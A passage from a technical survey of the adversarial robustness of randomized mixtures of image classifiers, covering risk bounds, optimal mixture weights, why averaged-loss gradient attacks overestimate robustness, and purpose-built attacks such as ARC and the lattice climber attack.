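If D is smaller than the gap, the risk either only rises or only falls as weight shifts from one member to the other, so the defender should deploy the more robust member alone. If D equals the gap, the even mixture and the better member tie. The previous section showed that an even mixture beats its best member when D exceeds the gap. Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that if even weights don't help, no other weights will.

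If R_1 = 0.55, R_2 = 0.58 and D = 0.10, the gap of 0.03 between the risks is smaller than D, so mixing helps. The even mixture has a risk of (0.55 + 0.58 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.515, which raises robust accuracy from 45% for the better member to 48.5%. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a risk of 0.522, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.543. If R_2 were 0.66 instead, the gap would be 0.11, the even mixture would have a risk of 0.555, and the defender would do best to use member 1 alone.

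The gain over the better member is half the amount by which D exceeds the gap between the two members' risks, or 0.035 in this example. A defender can therefore increase the gain by making more points separately vulnerable or by bringing the weaker member's risk closer to the stronger one's.

The best weights never reflect a moderate difference in robustness, which may seem surprising. Dbouk and Shanbhag mention that Vorobeychik and Li found something similar in 2014 for a different problem, in which an attacker uses queries to reverse engineer the defender's classifier.

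Pinot and colleagues tried a range of weights for boosted adversarial training and settled on 0.9 for an adversarially trained network and 0.1 for a second network. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that, by the theorem, such weights can never be the unique optimum. They also report that the second network has a risk of 1, meaning that an attacker can fool it on every image.

Suppose the first network in such a mixture has a risk of 0.58, as Pinot and colleagues measured for adversarial training. D cannot exceed 0.58, because the first network is vulnerable at every separately vulnerable point. With D at this maximum, the mixture's risk is 0.9 · 0.58 + 0.1 · 1 − 0.1 · 0.58 = 0.564. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 43.6%, against 42% for the first network alone. If an evaluator measures more than 43.6%, the attack must have missed some perturbations that work.

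The same reasoning applies to every two-member mixture. D is at most the smaller of the two risks, so the even mixture's risk is at least half the larger one. For risks of 0.55 and 0.58, this lower bound is 0.29, and the mixture reaches it only if every point where member 1 is vulnerable is separately vulnerable.

### Limits for any number of members

Number the members from most to least robust, so that R_1 is the smallest risk and R_m the largest. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for any choice of weights

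min over k of (R_k / k) ≤ R(q) ≤ R_m

The upper bound follows from the inequality in the first section. The mixture's risk is at most the weighted average of its members' risks, which is at most the largest of those risks.

The lower bound takes more work. Write c for the smallest value of R_k / k, so that R_k is at least k · c for every k. There is a short argument:

1. At each data point, the attacker can at least fool the heaviest vulnerable member. The worst-case error is therefore no smaller than that member's weight.
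2. Sort the weights from heaviest to lightest as w_1 to w_m, and set w_(m+1) = 0. The weight of the heaviest vulnerable member equals the sum of the steps w_j − w_(j+1) over every j for which at least one of the j heaviest members is vulnerable.
3. The share of data points at which at least one of the j heaviest members is vulnerable is no smaller than the largest risk among those j members. This in turn is at least R_j, the j-th smallest risk overall, and so at least j · c.
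4. Averaging over the data, R(q) is at least c times the sum of j · (w_j − w_(j+1)). That sum equals w_1 + … + w_m, which is 1, so R(q) is at least c.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own proof is longer, but it also begins by counting only the heaviest vulnerable member at each point. They then rearrange which members are vulnerable at which points, without changing any member's risk or raising the bound. They stop when, wherever a member is vulnerable, all the less robust members are vulnerable too. For this arrangement, they can calculate the minimum over the weights directly.

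The arrangement also shows why nobody can improve the lower bound without more information. Suppose only one perturbation can fool each member, and it is different for each. Let member i be vulnerable on a share R_i of the data, and nest these shares so that each contains the one before. If the defender puts equal weight on the k most robust members, an attacker can fool one of them, but never two at once, on a share R_k of the data, and none of them elsewhere. The risk is therefore exactly R_k / k, and the k that minimizes it gives the lower bound. The upper bound is also tight, because a defender can put all the weight on the least robust member.

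### What the limits mean for a defender

No mixture is less robust than its worst member, so randomizing among members that are about equally robust can do little harm, even if their vulnerabilities overlap completely. But a mixture that puts too much weight on a much weaker member can be far less robust than its best member.

The lower bound on a mixture's risk describes the best case and is a poor estimate of the actual risk. For m members with the same risk r, the bound is r/m, which assumes that no perturbation fools two of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag independently trained four ResNet-18 networks, with measured risks of about 0.51 to 0.52. The lower bound for their mixture is about 0.13, but its measured risk was 0.49.

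The bound is more useful for judging whether a weak member could be worth including. Suppose two members have risks of 0.50 and 0.55. Their mixture's risk is at least 0.55 / 2 = 0.275. Adding a third member with a risk of 0.80 lowers the bound only to about 0.267, and adding one with a risk of 0.90 doesn't lower it, since 0.90 / 3 = 0.30 is more than 0.275.

Dbouk and Shanbhag turn this into a rule of thumb for training members one after another: the risk of member k + 1 should be at most 1 + 1/k times that of member k. The second member's risk can be up to twice the first's, and the third's up to one and a half times the second's. Only the condition on the second member is necessary. If its risk is more than twice the first's, the first member alone always does better than a mixture of the two. A later member can exceed its bound and still help, because the earlier members may share many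 vulnerabilities, leaving their mixture far from its limit.

If every member except the first has a risk of 1, the lower bound on the mixture's risk is the smaller of R_1 and 1/m, where m is the number of members. Such a mixture can have a lower risk than its first member only if m is greater than 1/R_1. With R_1 = 0.50, adding one such member cannot lower the risk, but adding two might.

One of Dbouk and Shanbhag's constructions shows that two can be enough. On half of the data, one perturbation fools member 1 and another fools members 2 and 3 together. On the other half, member 1 is safe, but one perturbation fools member 2 and another fools member 3. Deployed alone, member 1 has a risk of 0.5, and members 2 and 3 each have a risk of 1. A mixture with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has an error of 1/2 on the first half of the data and 1/4 on the second, for a risk of 0.375.

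### Averaged ensembles have no such upper bound

An averaged ensemble can be less robust than all of its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag demonstrate this with two linear classifiers in the plane, which answer "class 1" when their score is at least zero and "class 2" otherwise. At a point (a, b), member 1's score is a + b and member 2's is a − b. The data consists of two points, both in class 1:

| Data point | Member 1's score | Member 2's score | Total |
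|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each member classifies one point correctly and the other incorrectly. Its decision boundary is a Euclidean distance of 1/√2 (about 0.71) from the point it gets right, so an attacker with a smaller budget cannot make it misclassify that point. If the two points are equally likely, each member therefore has an adversarial risk of 1/2 against such an attacker, and so does every mixture of the two.

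The averaged ensemble has a negative total at both points, so it gets both wrong and has a risk of 1. It fails even without an attack, because each member is more confident where it is wrong than where it is right. In a mixture, a member's confidence has no effect on the result.

Deterministic combinations aren't inferior in general. The "either" rule from the two-class theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, which answers "class 1" whenever at least one member does, would be right at both points under every allowed perturbation, so its risk would be zero. Dbouk and Shanbhag's example shows only that robust members alone don't guarantee a robust average, and they caution against concluding from it that averaged ensembles are inherently more vulnerable.

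### Finding the best weights

For two members, a defender only has to compare the even mixture with the better member. For three, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that one of ten candidates is always optimal:

- any one member alone (three candidates);
- an even mixture of any two members (three candidates);
- weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in any order (three candidates);
- weights of 1/3 each.

To see where these come from, we can start with weights where q_1 ≥ q_2 ≥ q_3. This ordering settles every comparison between the attacker's options except whether q_1 is larger than q_2 + q_3. For example, fooling member 1 is worth at least as much as fooling member 2, and fooling members 1 and 2 is worth at least as much as fooling any other pair. The line q_1 = q_2 + q_3 splits the possible weights into two triangles. R(q) is linear on each triangle, so its minimum on each is at a corner. The corners are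 (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Repeating this for the other five orderings gives the list of ten.

The published proof lists only 12 of the 19 configurations for three members. The result still holds, because in the other seven the ordering of the weights alone determines the maximum. All ten candidates are needed, because each is the only optimal one for some distribution of the data.

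In the example with four images, the best candidate is (1/2, 1/2, 0), with a risk of 0.375, compared with 0.4625 for the weights used there and 0.50 for the best single member. Member 3 gets no weight because it is vulnerable at the second image, where the others are safe, and adds no protection at the first.

Listing candidates soon becomes impractical, because four members already have 167 possible configurations and five have 7,580. For larger mixtures, Dbouk and Shanbhag use a subgradient method, which repeatedly steps downhill on a function that may have sharp bends. The method alternates between attacking and reweighting, like the first algorithm of Meunier and colleagues in the previous section. The subgradient, which takes the place of the slope at a bend, is the vector g whose entry g_i is the share of the attacked training points that member i misclassifies.

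The main difference is that Dbouk and Shanbhag's steps shrink from round to round. In round t, they move the weights by a/t times g, where a is a constant. They prove that the risk on the training data converges to the optimum, but the guarantee improves only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For four members, starting from equal weights and with a well-chosen a, 10,000 rounds guarantee a risk within about 0.23 of the optimum, compared with 0.04 for Meunier and colleagues' fixed step.

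The method can detect a member that makes the mixture less robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag applied it to five small networks they had trained with a method meant for averaged ensembles. It gave the first four networks a weight of 0.25 each and dropped the fifth, whose measured risk was 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the first. Measured robust accuracy rose from 48.05% with equal weights to 48.91%. The fifth network's risk was only about 1.1 times the fourth's, which satisfies the rule of thumb, so a member can meet the rule and still not be worth including.

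Both guarantees assume an exact attack on the whole mixture in every round. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that finding such an attack is NP-hard even when all members are linear and equally weighted. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) has a similar hardness result for linear members and notes that standard methods for solving such games also need a procedure for finding the best response. Dbouk and Shanbhag instead use their own approximate attack, ARC.

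An attack that misses perturbations can also lead the search to the wrong weights. Suppose the attack in the four-image example finds perturbation A at the first image but misses B, which fools members 2 and 3. The estimated risk is then 1/4 · q_1 + 1/4 · q_3 + 1/4, so the search puts all the weight on member 2, for an estimated risk of 0.25. The true risk is 0.50, which is higher than the 0.375 that an even mixture of members 1 and 2 would give.

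## Why do standard attacks overestimate the robustness of a mixture?

The first robustness figures for mixtures came from projected gradient descent (PGD) on the weighted average of the members' losses. This attack was adapted from a technique that worked well against other randomized defences, but against a mixture it can miss perturbations that work, even with exact gradients and unlimited iterations.

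### Averaging over the randomness

If a defence is random, a gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as one of three ways a defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Of the nine defences it examined from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, seven relied on making gradients useless. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

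Their method for random defences is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and others had first developed to make adversarial examples that survive real-world distortions. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker maximizes the average loss over t:

average over t of L(h, t(x + δ), y)

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so in each round the attacker samples several transformations, averages their gradients and takes a step.

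Two of the seven defences relied mainly on randomness. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of a network's neurons at each prediction. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws per round, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero at the usual budget. The other defence, introduced in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros. The paper reported higher accuracy under every attack tried. The strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. The paper dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried it out by sampling and reduced accuracy to zero.

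Later randomized defences were also broken. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the Barrage of Random Transforms, which had impressive results on the large image collection ImageNet, lasted three years before other researchers broke it. A simple adaptation of AutoAttack defeated another defence by Panousis and colleagues.

Some randomized defences are robust, but mostly for reasons other than their randomness. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any perturbation. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern. Most of the robustness therefore came from the deterministic cleaning step. A similar defence based on an energy model was almost equally robust with and without fresh noise.

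This record helps explain why the RobustBench leaderboard excludes randomized classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write in *RobustBench* that randomness makes standard attacks much less effective by adding variance to the attacker's gradient estimates, and that expectation over transformation often solves this problem but not always. They add that robust accuracy has a different definition for a random classifier, because its answer can change from run to run. They say they will lift the restriction if someone develops a reliable standard evaluation.

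### From random transformations to random members

A mixture seems like an easy case, because the attacker knows every member and every weight and can compute the average exactly. There are two ways to do so. The expected-loss attack averages the members' losses:

maximize q_1 · L(h_1, x + δ, y) + … + q_m · L(h_m, x + δ, y)

An attack on a mixture can average the members' losses, or it can average their class scores and compute a single loss from the result. The second method amounts to attacking the averaged ensemble. Pinot and colleagues averaged the losses because scores from different networks can have very different ranges. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the two methods in 2022 and found that the choice made little or no difference.

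To evaluate their two-member mixture, Pinot and colleagues computed the average exactly, ran the attack for five times as many rounds as in training, and checked that it had converged. The mixture kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

The 55% figure must be too high. The lower bound in the previous section implies that a mixture of two members with risks of 0.58 and 1 has at most 50% robust accuracy, whatever the weights.

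### Why cross-entropy is the wrong thing to average

Suppose L is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 if a member is wrong and 0 if it is right. The weighted average of the members' losses is then the mixture's probability of error, and an attacker who maximizes it finds the worst case. But the 0/1 loss is flat except where it jumps at a decision boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD needs a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy.

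For a single network with two classes, the substitution does little harm. The cross-entropy, or logistic loss, always rises as the network's output moves towards the wrong class, and it equals log 2 (about 0.693) exactly where the prediction changes. So a higher loss always means that the attacker is closer to success or further past it.

An attack can raise the average loss of a mixture without causing any member to misclassify the input. For example, the average loss can rise when the attack moves the input halfway to the decision boundaries of two members, although this causes no errors.

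The gradient shows how this happens. Take linear members with scores w_i · x + b_i, where a positive score means label +1 and a negative one means label −1. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that the gradient of the expected loss is

g = −y · (q_1 · λ_1 · w_1 + … + q_m · λ_m · w_m)

Here λ_i is the probability that member i assigns to the wrong label, which is always strictly between 0 and 1. Every coefficient q_i · λ_i is therefore positive, so every member contributes to each step, including members whose boundaries the attack can't reach and members that are already wrong. Those that are already wrong have a λ above 1/2, so they count for more than equally weighted members that are still right.

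Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that, for neural networks too, averaging either the losses or the outputs gives a positive combination of this kind. Both attacks therefore rest on the assumption that one perturbation can fool all the members at once.

The assumption that one perturbation can fool every network was a good one for earlier randomized defences, whose draws were slight variations on one network. Athalye and colleagues also tried counting an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10% under activation pruning and zero under random resizing. But a mixture can be more robust than its average member only at points where no single perturbation fools every vulnerable member, so the assumption is false wherever the mixture has this advantage.

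### Two members at 120 degrees

A mixture of two equally weighted linear classifiers illustrates the failure. Both classify the input correctly, each decision boundary is 0.8 away from it, and the attacker can move it by at most 1 in the Euclidean norm. The normals to the boundaries, w_1 and w_2, have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. A classifier's score is positive when its answer is correct, and because the normals have length 1, both scores start at 0.8.

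The attacker could use the whole budget to move straight towards the first boundary. The first score drops by 1, to −0.2, and member 1 is wrong. The same move changes the second score by −cos 120° = 0.5, so it rises to 1.3. The mixture is now wrong half the time.

The two members' gradients are equal in size at the start, so the expected-loss attack moves the input in the direction halfway between them. This direction is 60 degrees from each gradient, so a step of length 1 moves the input only cos 60° = 0.5 towards each boundary. Both scores fall to 0.3, and both members still classify the input correctly.

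The logistic loss at a score s is log(1 + e^(−s)), which gives:

| Perturbation | Scores | Losses | Summed loss | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.371 and 0.371 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Straight at member 1 | −0.2 and 1.3 | 0.798 and 0.241 | 1.039 | 1/2 |
| Average direction | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.554 and 0.554 | 1.109 | 0 |

The perturbation that fools neither member has the highest summed loss of all allowed perturbations. A perturbation that fools a member can reach a summed loss of at most about 1.103, by just crossing one boundary and using the rest of the budget to approach the other. A perfect optimizer would therefore return the perturbation that fools neither member, and an evaluator would record 100% accuracy at this point when the correct figure is 50%.

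The result depends on the angle θ between the normals. A step of length t in the average direction moves the input t · cos(θ/2) towards each boundary, so the nearest input that fools both members is at a distance of

0.8 / cos(θ/2)

This distance is within the budget only if cos(θ/2) is at least 0.8, so θ can be at most about 74 degrees. Below that limit, the average direction is the right one to attack along, and it fools both members. At 120 degrees the distance is 1.6, which is well over the budget.

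For these distances, the attack fails between about 74 and 130 degrees, because small gradient steps from almost any starting point lead to a perturbation that fools neither member. At wider angles, whichever member starts closer to an error dominates the gradient, and an attack with a random start usually fools that member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two linear members at angles from 0 to 180 degrees. Expected-loss PGD fell short of the optimum at some angles, and ARC, an attack built for mixtures, fell short at others.

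*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) measured the overestimate on real images of handwritten digits, using five linear classifiers that were each trained with a different random 75% of the pixels blanked out. The mean accuracy of the five is also the accuracy of an equally weighted mixture of them. On a task with three digits, it was 31.4% under a perturbation chosen to fool the averaged classifier and 12% under the best single perturbation against the five. With two digits, the figures were 33.8% and 12.8%. Attacking the average therefore overestimated robustness by about 20 percentage points. That attack used the exact solution for a linear model, so poor optimization does not explain the gap.

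The paper also proposes a loss that drops to zero once a member is wrong, so the attack stops trying to fool that member. On five ImageNet networks, PGD on the average of these losses reduced mean accuracy to 16.2%, compared with 26.2% for an attack on the averaged outputs. For linear members, the paper proves that the method approaches the best attack whenever some allowed perturbation fools every member.

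But this loss does not help in the example at 120 degrees. The attacker tries to reduce the sum of the members' remaining positive scores. The average direction leaves a sum of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while any perturbation that fools one member leaves at least 0.68 for the other, so the attacker again picks the average direction, which fools neither.

### What Dbouk and Shanbhag proved

Dbouk and Shanbhag turned these observations into two theorems. The first is about auxiliary classifiers. For any mixture of two-class linear members and any data point, it says that each round of the expected-loss attack has exactly the same output as a round of ordinary PGD against some single linear classifier. The normal of this auxiliary classifier is the weighted sum in the gradient formula above:

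q_1 · λ_1 · w_1 + … + q_m · λ_m · w_m

The auxiliary classifier can change from round to round as the λ values change. The attack therefore targets a classifier that need not be in the mixture, and fooling it does not guarantee fooling any of the mixture's members. In the example, the auxiliary classifier's normal lies halfway between w_1 and w_2.

The second theorem uses a minimal requirement called consistency. An attack is consistent if it always finds a perturbation that lowers the mixture's accuracy when every member classifies the input correctly and such a perturbation exists. The perturbation need not be the one that lowers accuracy the most. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the expected-loss attack is not consistent.

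The proof uses two equally weighted members with opposite normals, w and −w, and the same positive score b at the input. In one dimension, with w = 1 and the input at 0, member 1 is correct above −b and member 2 is correct below b. With a budget of 2b, the attacker can cross either boundary, and the true worst-case error is 1/2. But if the attack starts where the two scores are equal, as they are at the input, the members' gradients cancel, so the attack never moves and the measured error is zero.

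This counterexample is fragile because almost any random start makes the two scores unequal. The example at 120 degrees is more worrying in practice because a random start does not help there.

### Why restarts did not help

Evaluators often strengthen PGD by running it from several random starting points and keeping the best result. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried this on a mixture of two ResNet-20 networks, which they had trained on CIFAR-10 with the boosted method of Pinot and colleagues. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

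| Version of the expected-loss attack | Maximum norm, ε = 8/255 | Euclidean norm, ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No random start | 61.10% | 69.21% |
| One random start | 62.80% | 69.28% |
| Ten random restarts | 62.95% | 70.14% |

The extra effort made the attack slightly weaker. This would be strange for a single network, but it fits the analysis above. For each image, the attacker keeps whichever of the ten results has the highest expected loss. Suppose that in the two-member example one run stops at the perturbation aimed at member 1, and another reaches the average direction. The first result causes an error half the time and has a summed loss of 1.039. The second never causes an error, but its summed loss is 1.109, so the attacker keeps it and discards the first.

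If the attacker selected results by the mixture's actual error instead, extra restarts could never weaken the attack. This would only partly solve the problem, because each run would still maximize the same misleading loss.

### Warning signs that do not appear

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients:

- one-step attacks work better than repeated steps;
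- black-box attacks work better than white-box ones;
- attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Many researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this for defences that inject noise, because the five signs don't cover every case.

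The five signs don't cover the two-member example either. At least three of them are absent, even though the measured accuracy at a budget of 1 is wrong. The average direction fools both members once the budget exceeds 1.6, so the attack's success rises as the budget grows and reaches 100% when the budget is large. Random search would not expose the problem in an image with 3,072 numbers, because fooling a member takes 80% of the budget in one particular direction, and a random perturbation typically has only about 2% of its length in any given direction.

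The recommended check, fixing the random draw, is not enough here. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests confirming that the attack works with the randomness switched off, then restoring the randomness gradually and checking that the success rate falls. In the example, PGD fools either member alone, but when the draw is random again, its success rate falls to zero instead of the correct value of 1/2.

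A better check is to compare the result with an attack on one member alone. An attacker can always ignore the other members, so the mixture's risk is at least q_i · R_i for every member i. Dbouk and Shanbhag's mixture gave about 90% of the weight to its first network, which had a robust accuracy of 45.66% under ordinary PGD. Even if the second network had classified all of those attacked images correctly, the mixture's accuracy would have been at most 0.9 · 45.66% + 0.1 · 100%, or about 51%. The expected-loss attack had given an estimate of 61.10%.

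Dbouk and Shanbhag made the same comparison and found that, when the first network had at least 80% of the weight, attacking it alone was much more effective than any version of the standard attacks that averaged over both networks. Their own attack, ARC, was more effective still.

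## How do attacks built for mixtures look for the worst case?

The expected-loss attack pushes an input towards every member's decision boundary at once, even when no allowed perturbation fools all the members. An attack built for mixtures must also choose which members to target. A mixture of m members has at most 2^m sets to choose from, and the attacker looks for the set with the largest total weight for which a single allowed perturbation fools every member.

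### Ordering the sets of members

In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define the common vulnerability region of a set of members as the allowed inputs that fool those members and no others. The mixture's error anywhere in this region is the total weight of those members.

Their example has four members, and these are the sets with a non-empty region:

| Number of members fooled | Sets |
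|---|---|
| Three | {1, 2, 3} |
| Two | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} |
| One | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| None | ∅ |

The set {2, 4} is missing because no allowed perturbation fools both of those members. The set {2, 3} is missing because every perturbation that fools members 2 and 3 also fools member 1.

An attacker never loses by moving from one set in the table to another that contains it, for example from {1} to {1, 2} and then to {1, 2, 3}. But neither {1, 2, 3} nor {3, 4} contains the other, so which one is better for the attacker depends on the weights. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this partially ordered collection of sets the adversarial lattice of the data point.

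A set is maximal if no other set in the lattice contains it. Here the maximal sets are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. If the members have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, these sets have total weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, so the attacker should fool members 3 and 4. With equal weights, the best set is {1, 2, 3}, with a total weight of 0.75.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use the lattice to define three properties that an attack might have:

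- An effective attack raises the mixture's error whenever some allowed perturbation does.
- A maximal attack always finds a perturbation that fools a maximal set.
- An optimal attack always reaches the highest possible error.

With weights of 0.1 to 0.4, an effective attack might stop after fooling only classifier 1, for an error of 0.1. A maximal attack reaches an error of at least 0.5, and an optimal one reaches 0.7.

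Effectiveness is nearly the same as Dbouk and Shanbhag's consistency property, which covers only data points that every member classifies correctly before the attack. A maximal attack is also effective at those points, but it may not be at others. For example, suppose member 1 already misclassifies the unaltered image and {1} is a maximal set. The attack can then return {1} and leave the error unchanged, even if another perturbation fools two members with larger weights.

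An optimal attack is NP-hard to compute even when all members are linear, so practical attacks have weaker guarantees.

### A loss that ignores members already fooled

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* is older than the lattice formulation, but its authors, Juan Perdomo and Yaron Singer, supplied a component that later attacks use. The previous section mentioned their loss, which drops to zero once a member is wrong. For a linear member with score f_i and labels +1 and −1, this reverse hinge loss is

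max(y · f_i(x + δ), 0)

The product y · f_i is positive when the member classifies the input correctly, so the attacker tries to reduce the loss to zero. The loss is convex in δ because it is the larger of zero and a linear function. A weighted sum of such losses and the set of allowed perturbations are both convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. An attacker who raises the cross-entropy instead is maximizing a convex function, which can have several local maxima.

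Perdomo and Singer prove that if the members' normals have length 1, then after ε²/τ² steps, the average of the perturbations visited has a loss within τ of the minimum. For a budget of ε = 1 and τ = 0.01, this takes 10,000 steps.

A low summed loss is a reliable guide only if some allowed perturbation fools every member, and none does in the example with two members at 120 degrees.

Perdomo and Singer also give an exact method for mixtures of a few linear members. Each of the m members outputs one of k labels, so there are k^m possible patterns. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a convex region, and a standard optimization routine finds the smallest perturbation that reaches it. The attacker does this for every pattern and, among the perturbations within the budget, picks the one for which the wrong members have the greatest total weight. With five members, this takes at most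 243 calculations for three classes and 100,000 for ten.

### An attacker who randomizes too

Perdomo and Singer wanted to attack a defender whose weights the attacker does not know. Their attacker prepares several perturbations of an image and draws one at random, trying to make even the hardest member to fool err as often as possible. They compute the perturbations by playing a game against an imaginary defender:

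1. Give all members equal weight.
2. Find the best perturbation against the current weights and store it.
3. Multiply the weight of every member that it fools by a factor slightly below 1, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.
4. After T rounds, draw one of the T stored perturbations with equal probability.

Members that escape one perturbation gain relative weight, so later perturbations tend to target them. If step 2 is exact, 4 · ln(m)/τ² rounds bring the attacker within τ of the best achievable result. For five members and τ = 0.1, this is 644 rounds. Perdomo and Singer ran 30 rounds in their experiments.

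They tested the scheme on the five linear classifiers from the previous section, using the task with two digits. The best single perturbation left a mean accuracy of 12.8%, but at least one member was still right on 34% of the images, and a defender who somehow knew which member that was could use it. The randomized attack left a slightly higher mean accuracy of 13.6%, but the accuracy of the best member for each image averaged only 15%.

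Against a mixture with known, fixed weights, the attacker does not need to randomize, and the first round alone is the optimal attack if step 2 is exact. However, step 2 is hard to carry out. When Perdomo and Singer replaced the exact method with 40 steps of gradient descent on the reverse hinge losses, the mean accuracy after 30 rounds was 29.7%. More steps might have helped, but on about a third of the images no perturbation fooled all five members. For those images, the theory does not guarantee that a low summed loss means a high error.

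### ARC takes the members one at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC (short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers") to avoid summing losses. For linear members and two classes, it works as follows:

1. Sort the members from heaviest to lightest and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, find the direction g in which its boundary is nearest, and the distance ζ from the unaltered input to that boundary.
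3. Add a step of length β in direction g to the current perturbation, then rescale the result so that its size is exactly ε.
4. Keep the new perturbation unless it lowers the mixture's error. Return to step 2 until every member has had a turn.

The step has to be long, because rescaling can undo part of the progress towards the boundary. If the boundary is within reach of the budget (ζ < ε), ARC uses

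β = ε / (ε − ζ) · d + 0.05 · ε

where d is the distance from the current altered input to the boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this step is long enough to fool the member, whatever the current perturbation is.

It follows that ARC is consistent. Suppose every member is right on the unaltered input and at least one boundary is within reach. When ARC comes to that member, either an earlier step has already caused an error or this step will. After that, the rule in step 4 never lets the error fall. (Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe ARC as keeping only steps that strictly raise the error, but Dbouk and Shanbhag's rule also accepts ties.)

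In the example with two members at 120 degrees, both boundaries are 0.8 away and the budget is 1. ARC first moves straight toward member 1's boundary, which gives scores of −0.2 and 1.3. For member 2, d is 1.3 and β is 5 · 1.3 + 0.05 = 6.55. After rescaling, the scores are 1.17 and −0.19, so the perturbation now fools member 2 instead of member 1. The error is 1/2 after each step, which is the true worst case.

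If the angle is 70 degrees instead, a perturbation halfway between the two directions barely fools both members, with scores of −0.02 each. ARC again starts with member 1, and the scores become −0.2 and 0.46. The formula then gives a step of length β = 2.34, and after rescaling the scores are 0.17 and −0.14. This long step fools member 2, but member 1 is no longer fooled. A step of length 1 would have fooled both, so ARC reports an error of 1/2 when the correct figure is 1.

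Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments. ARC can miss a perturbation that fools two linear members at once if the region where both are wrong is very small. So ARC is not maximal for linear members, though it is effective at points where all of them start out right.

The order in which ARC attacks the members also matters. When the weights are equal, sorting by weight is arbitrary, and always using the same order can favour some members over others. Dbouk and Shanbhag later randomized the order in a variant called ARC-R. Across nine equally weighted mixtures trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points lower under ARC-R than under ARC.

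### LCA builds up a pool

The lattice climber attack (LCA) combines the two ideas above. Like ARC, it considers the members in sequence, but it tries to keep fooling every member it has already fooled. Those members form a pool, which starts empty.

LCA tries each member of the mixture once. It adds the member to a pool and runs PGD on the pool's average reverse hinge loss, starting from the current perturbation. If the loss reaches zero, the new perturbation fools every member of the pool, so LCA keeps both the perturbation and the new member. Otherwise, it removes the member and returns to the previous perturbation.

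With two classes and linear members, the loss is convex, so PGD with a suitable step size and enough steps finds a perturbation that fools the whole pool if one exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this to prove that LCA is maximal. One attempt per member is enough because the pool never shrinks. If no perturbation fools members 1, 2 and 4 together, for example, none fools any larger pool that contains all three.

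In the four-member lattice, if LCA tries the members in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it moves from {1} to {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3}, then rejects member 4. If it tries them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, it ends at {3, 4}. Both sets are maximal, but when members 1 to 4 have weights of 0.1 to 0.4, only {3, 4} is optimal.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues recommend starting LCA with the heaviest member. With two members, this makes LCA optimal, because it fools both if it can and otherwise fools the heavier one it can. With three members, LCA can miss the worst case. In the first section's example, the weights were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the attacker could fool either member 1 alone or members 2 and 3 together. LCA starts with member 1, cannot add either of the others, and stops at an error of 0.40, although the worst case is 0.60.

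ARC can do better than LCA here. Suppose all three members are linear, and members 2 and 3 share a boundary on the opposite side of the input from member 1's. After fooling member 1, ARC steps towards member 2. This step fools members 2 and 3 but no longer fools member 1. The error rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so ARC keeps the step. LCA cannot make this exchange because it never drops a member from its pool.

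For linear members and two classes, at least one order always makes LCA optimal, namely any order that begins with the members of the heaviest jointly foolable set. The attacker doesn't know this set in advance, and trying every order soon becomes impractical, with 120 orders for five members and 40,320 for eight. A few random orders are cheap, though, and an evaluator can keep whichever result causes the highest error. (Data mining has a similar problem, finding the largest groups of items that often occur together, and LCA resembles a randomized algorithm from that field.)

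### How the methods compare on two linear members

Using the same distances and budget as in the example above, we can compare the errors that the three attacks find with the correct ones:

| Angle between the members | Expected-loss attack | ARC | LCA | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 degrees | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
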